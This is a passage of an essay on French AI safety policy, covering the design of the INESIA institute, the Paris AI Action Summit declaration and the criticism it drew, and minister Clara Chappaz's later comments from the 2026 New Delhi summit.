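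At the first March hearing, Christelle D'Intorni, a right-wing MP, asked what resources INESIA would have and whether it would be just a small observatory. Chappaz called the design pragmatic, because pooling existing institutes avoided the cost of a new one. She named only one member, Inria, and gave no budget or staff numbers. She said the members could assess models' security and transparency, check their compliance with the AI Act, and help other evaluators measure performance.

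This arrangement has advantages, since the members already employed specialists and ANSSI was used to handling secret information. But the same specialists had other work, and checking legal compliance or commercial performance could easily take up the time available for studying severe risks. Britain gave the team that became its AI Safety Institute an initial £100 million. The French word *sécurité* adds to the uncertainty, since it covers both protecting a model from hackers and preventing it from harming people.

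Chappaz placed INESIA within the international network of AI safety institutes, which share methods for testing models. France has kept AI safety on its diplomatic agenda since she left. In the Assemblée nationale's *G7 numérique*, the MP Isabelle Rauch lists it first among the topics that France put to the G7's digital ministers.

### The summit declaration and its critics

About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the Paris declaration, which called for open, inclusive and ethical AI. Chappaz told the foreign affairs committee that it aimed to regulate the use of algorithms in sensitive areas. This overstated its force, since it set out non-binding principles. On safety, the declaration praised the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul and noted the voluntary promises companies had made there.

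The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance used his speech in Paris to attack "excessive" European regulation. The British government said the declaration was not clear enough about global governance and did not go far enough on national security. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at Ifri, told Coffey, a reporter for the French broadcaster RFI, that the refusals were "emblematic of international tensions". Chappaz said that Britain had worked hard on the preparations and that France still hoped to win it over.

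Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. He thought AI systems with the combined abilities of a "country of geniuses" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and that governments were moving too slowly on security risks and economic disruption. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also thought leaders had failed to take the major risks seriously. He had chaired an international scientific report on those risks, which came out less than two weeks before the summit. French groups such as CeSIA, an AI safety centre, and Pause IA, a campaign group, wanted the agenda to focus on the most severe risks.

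In Seoul, leading AI companies had promised to publish, by the time of the Paris summit, the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. Several, including Mistral, had not done so when the summit opened. The hosts could have pointed to this commitment and made the companies explain themselves in public, but the declaration only noted the companies' promises.

Chappaz told MPs that the organisers of the AI Action Summit had invited countries from all over the world, including those with no major AI companies, because a few large companies should not control the technology's development. The summit produced Current AI, a foundation with an initial €400 million for open models and projects in the public interest. In GZERO Media's *France's AI Action Summit maps a European vision for AI* (2025), Justin Vaïsse, the head of the Paris Peace Forum, defended Europe's "right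 to regulate". The article presents the move from "safety" to "action" as a search for balance between regulation and innovation. Chappaz said that safety had remained at the heart of the summit, whatever its title.

The organisers were right that unequal access and present harms need international action, and that a country without its own AI industry has a stake in both. But governments can also discuss these at the United Nations or the OECD. These summits were the main place where national leaders discussed catastrophic risks with the companies building the most advanced models, and in Paris those risks shared time with four other themes. The critics have the better argument on this point, even for someone who doubts Amodei's dates.

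### The New Delhi interview

After the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, Chappaz, by then an ambassador, returned to the question of who controls AI. In a written interview with Fondation France-Asie, she called AI "the geopolitical challenge of our generation" and said the question in New Delhi was who would write the rules.

She had raised the same concern about a few powerful states and companies in Parliament a year earlier. Her view of regulation's role has changed more. In March 2025 she promised that regulation would not hinder French companies, while in 2026 she treated the power to write the rules as worth competing for. The later position suits an ambassador, whose work is to negotiate with other governments. It also gives France a reason to care about regulation regardless of how well Mistral is doing.
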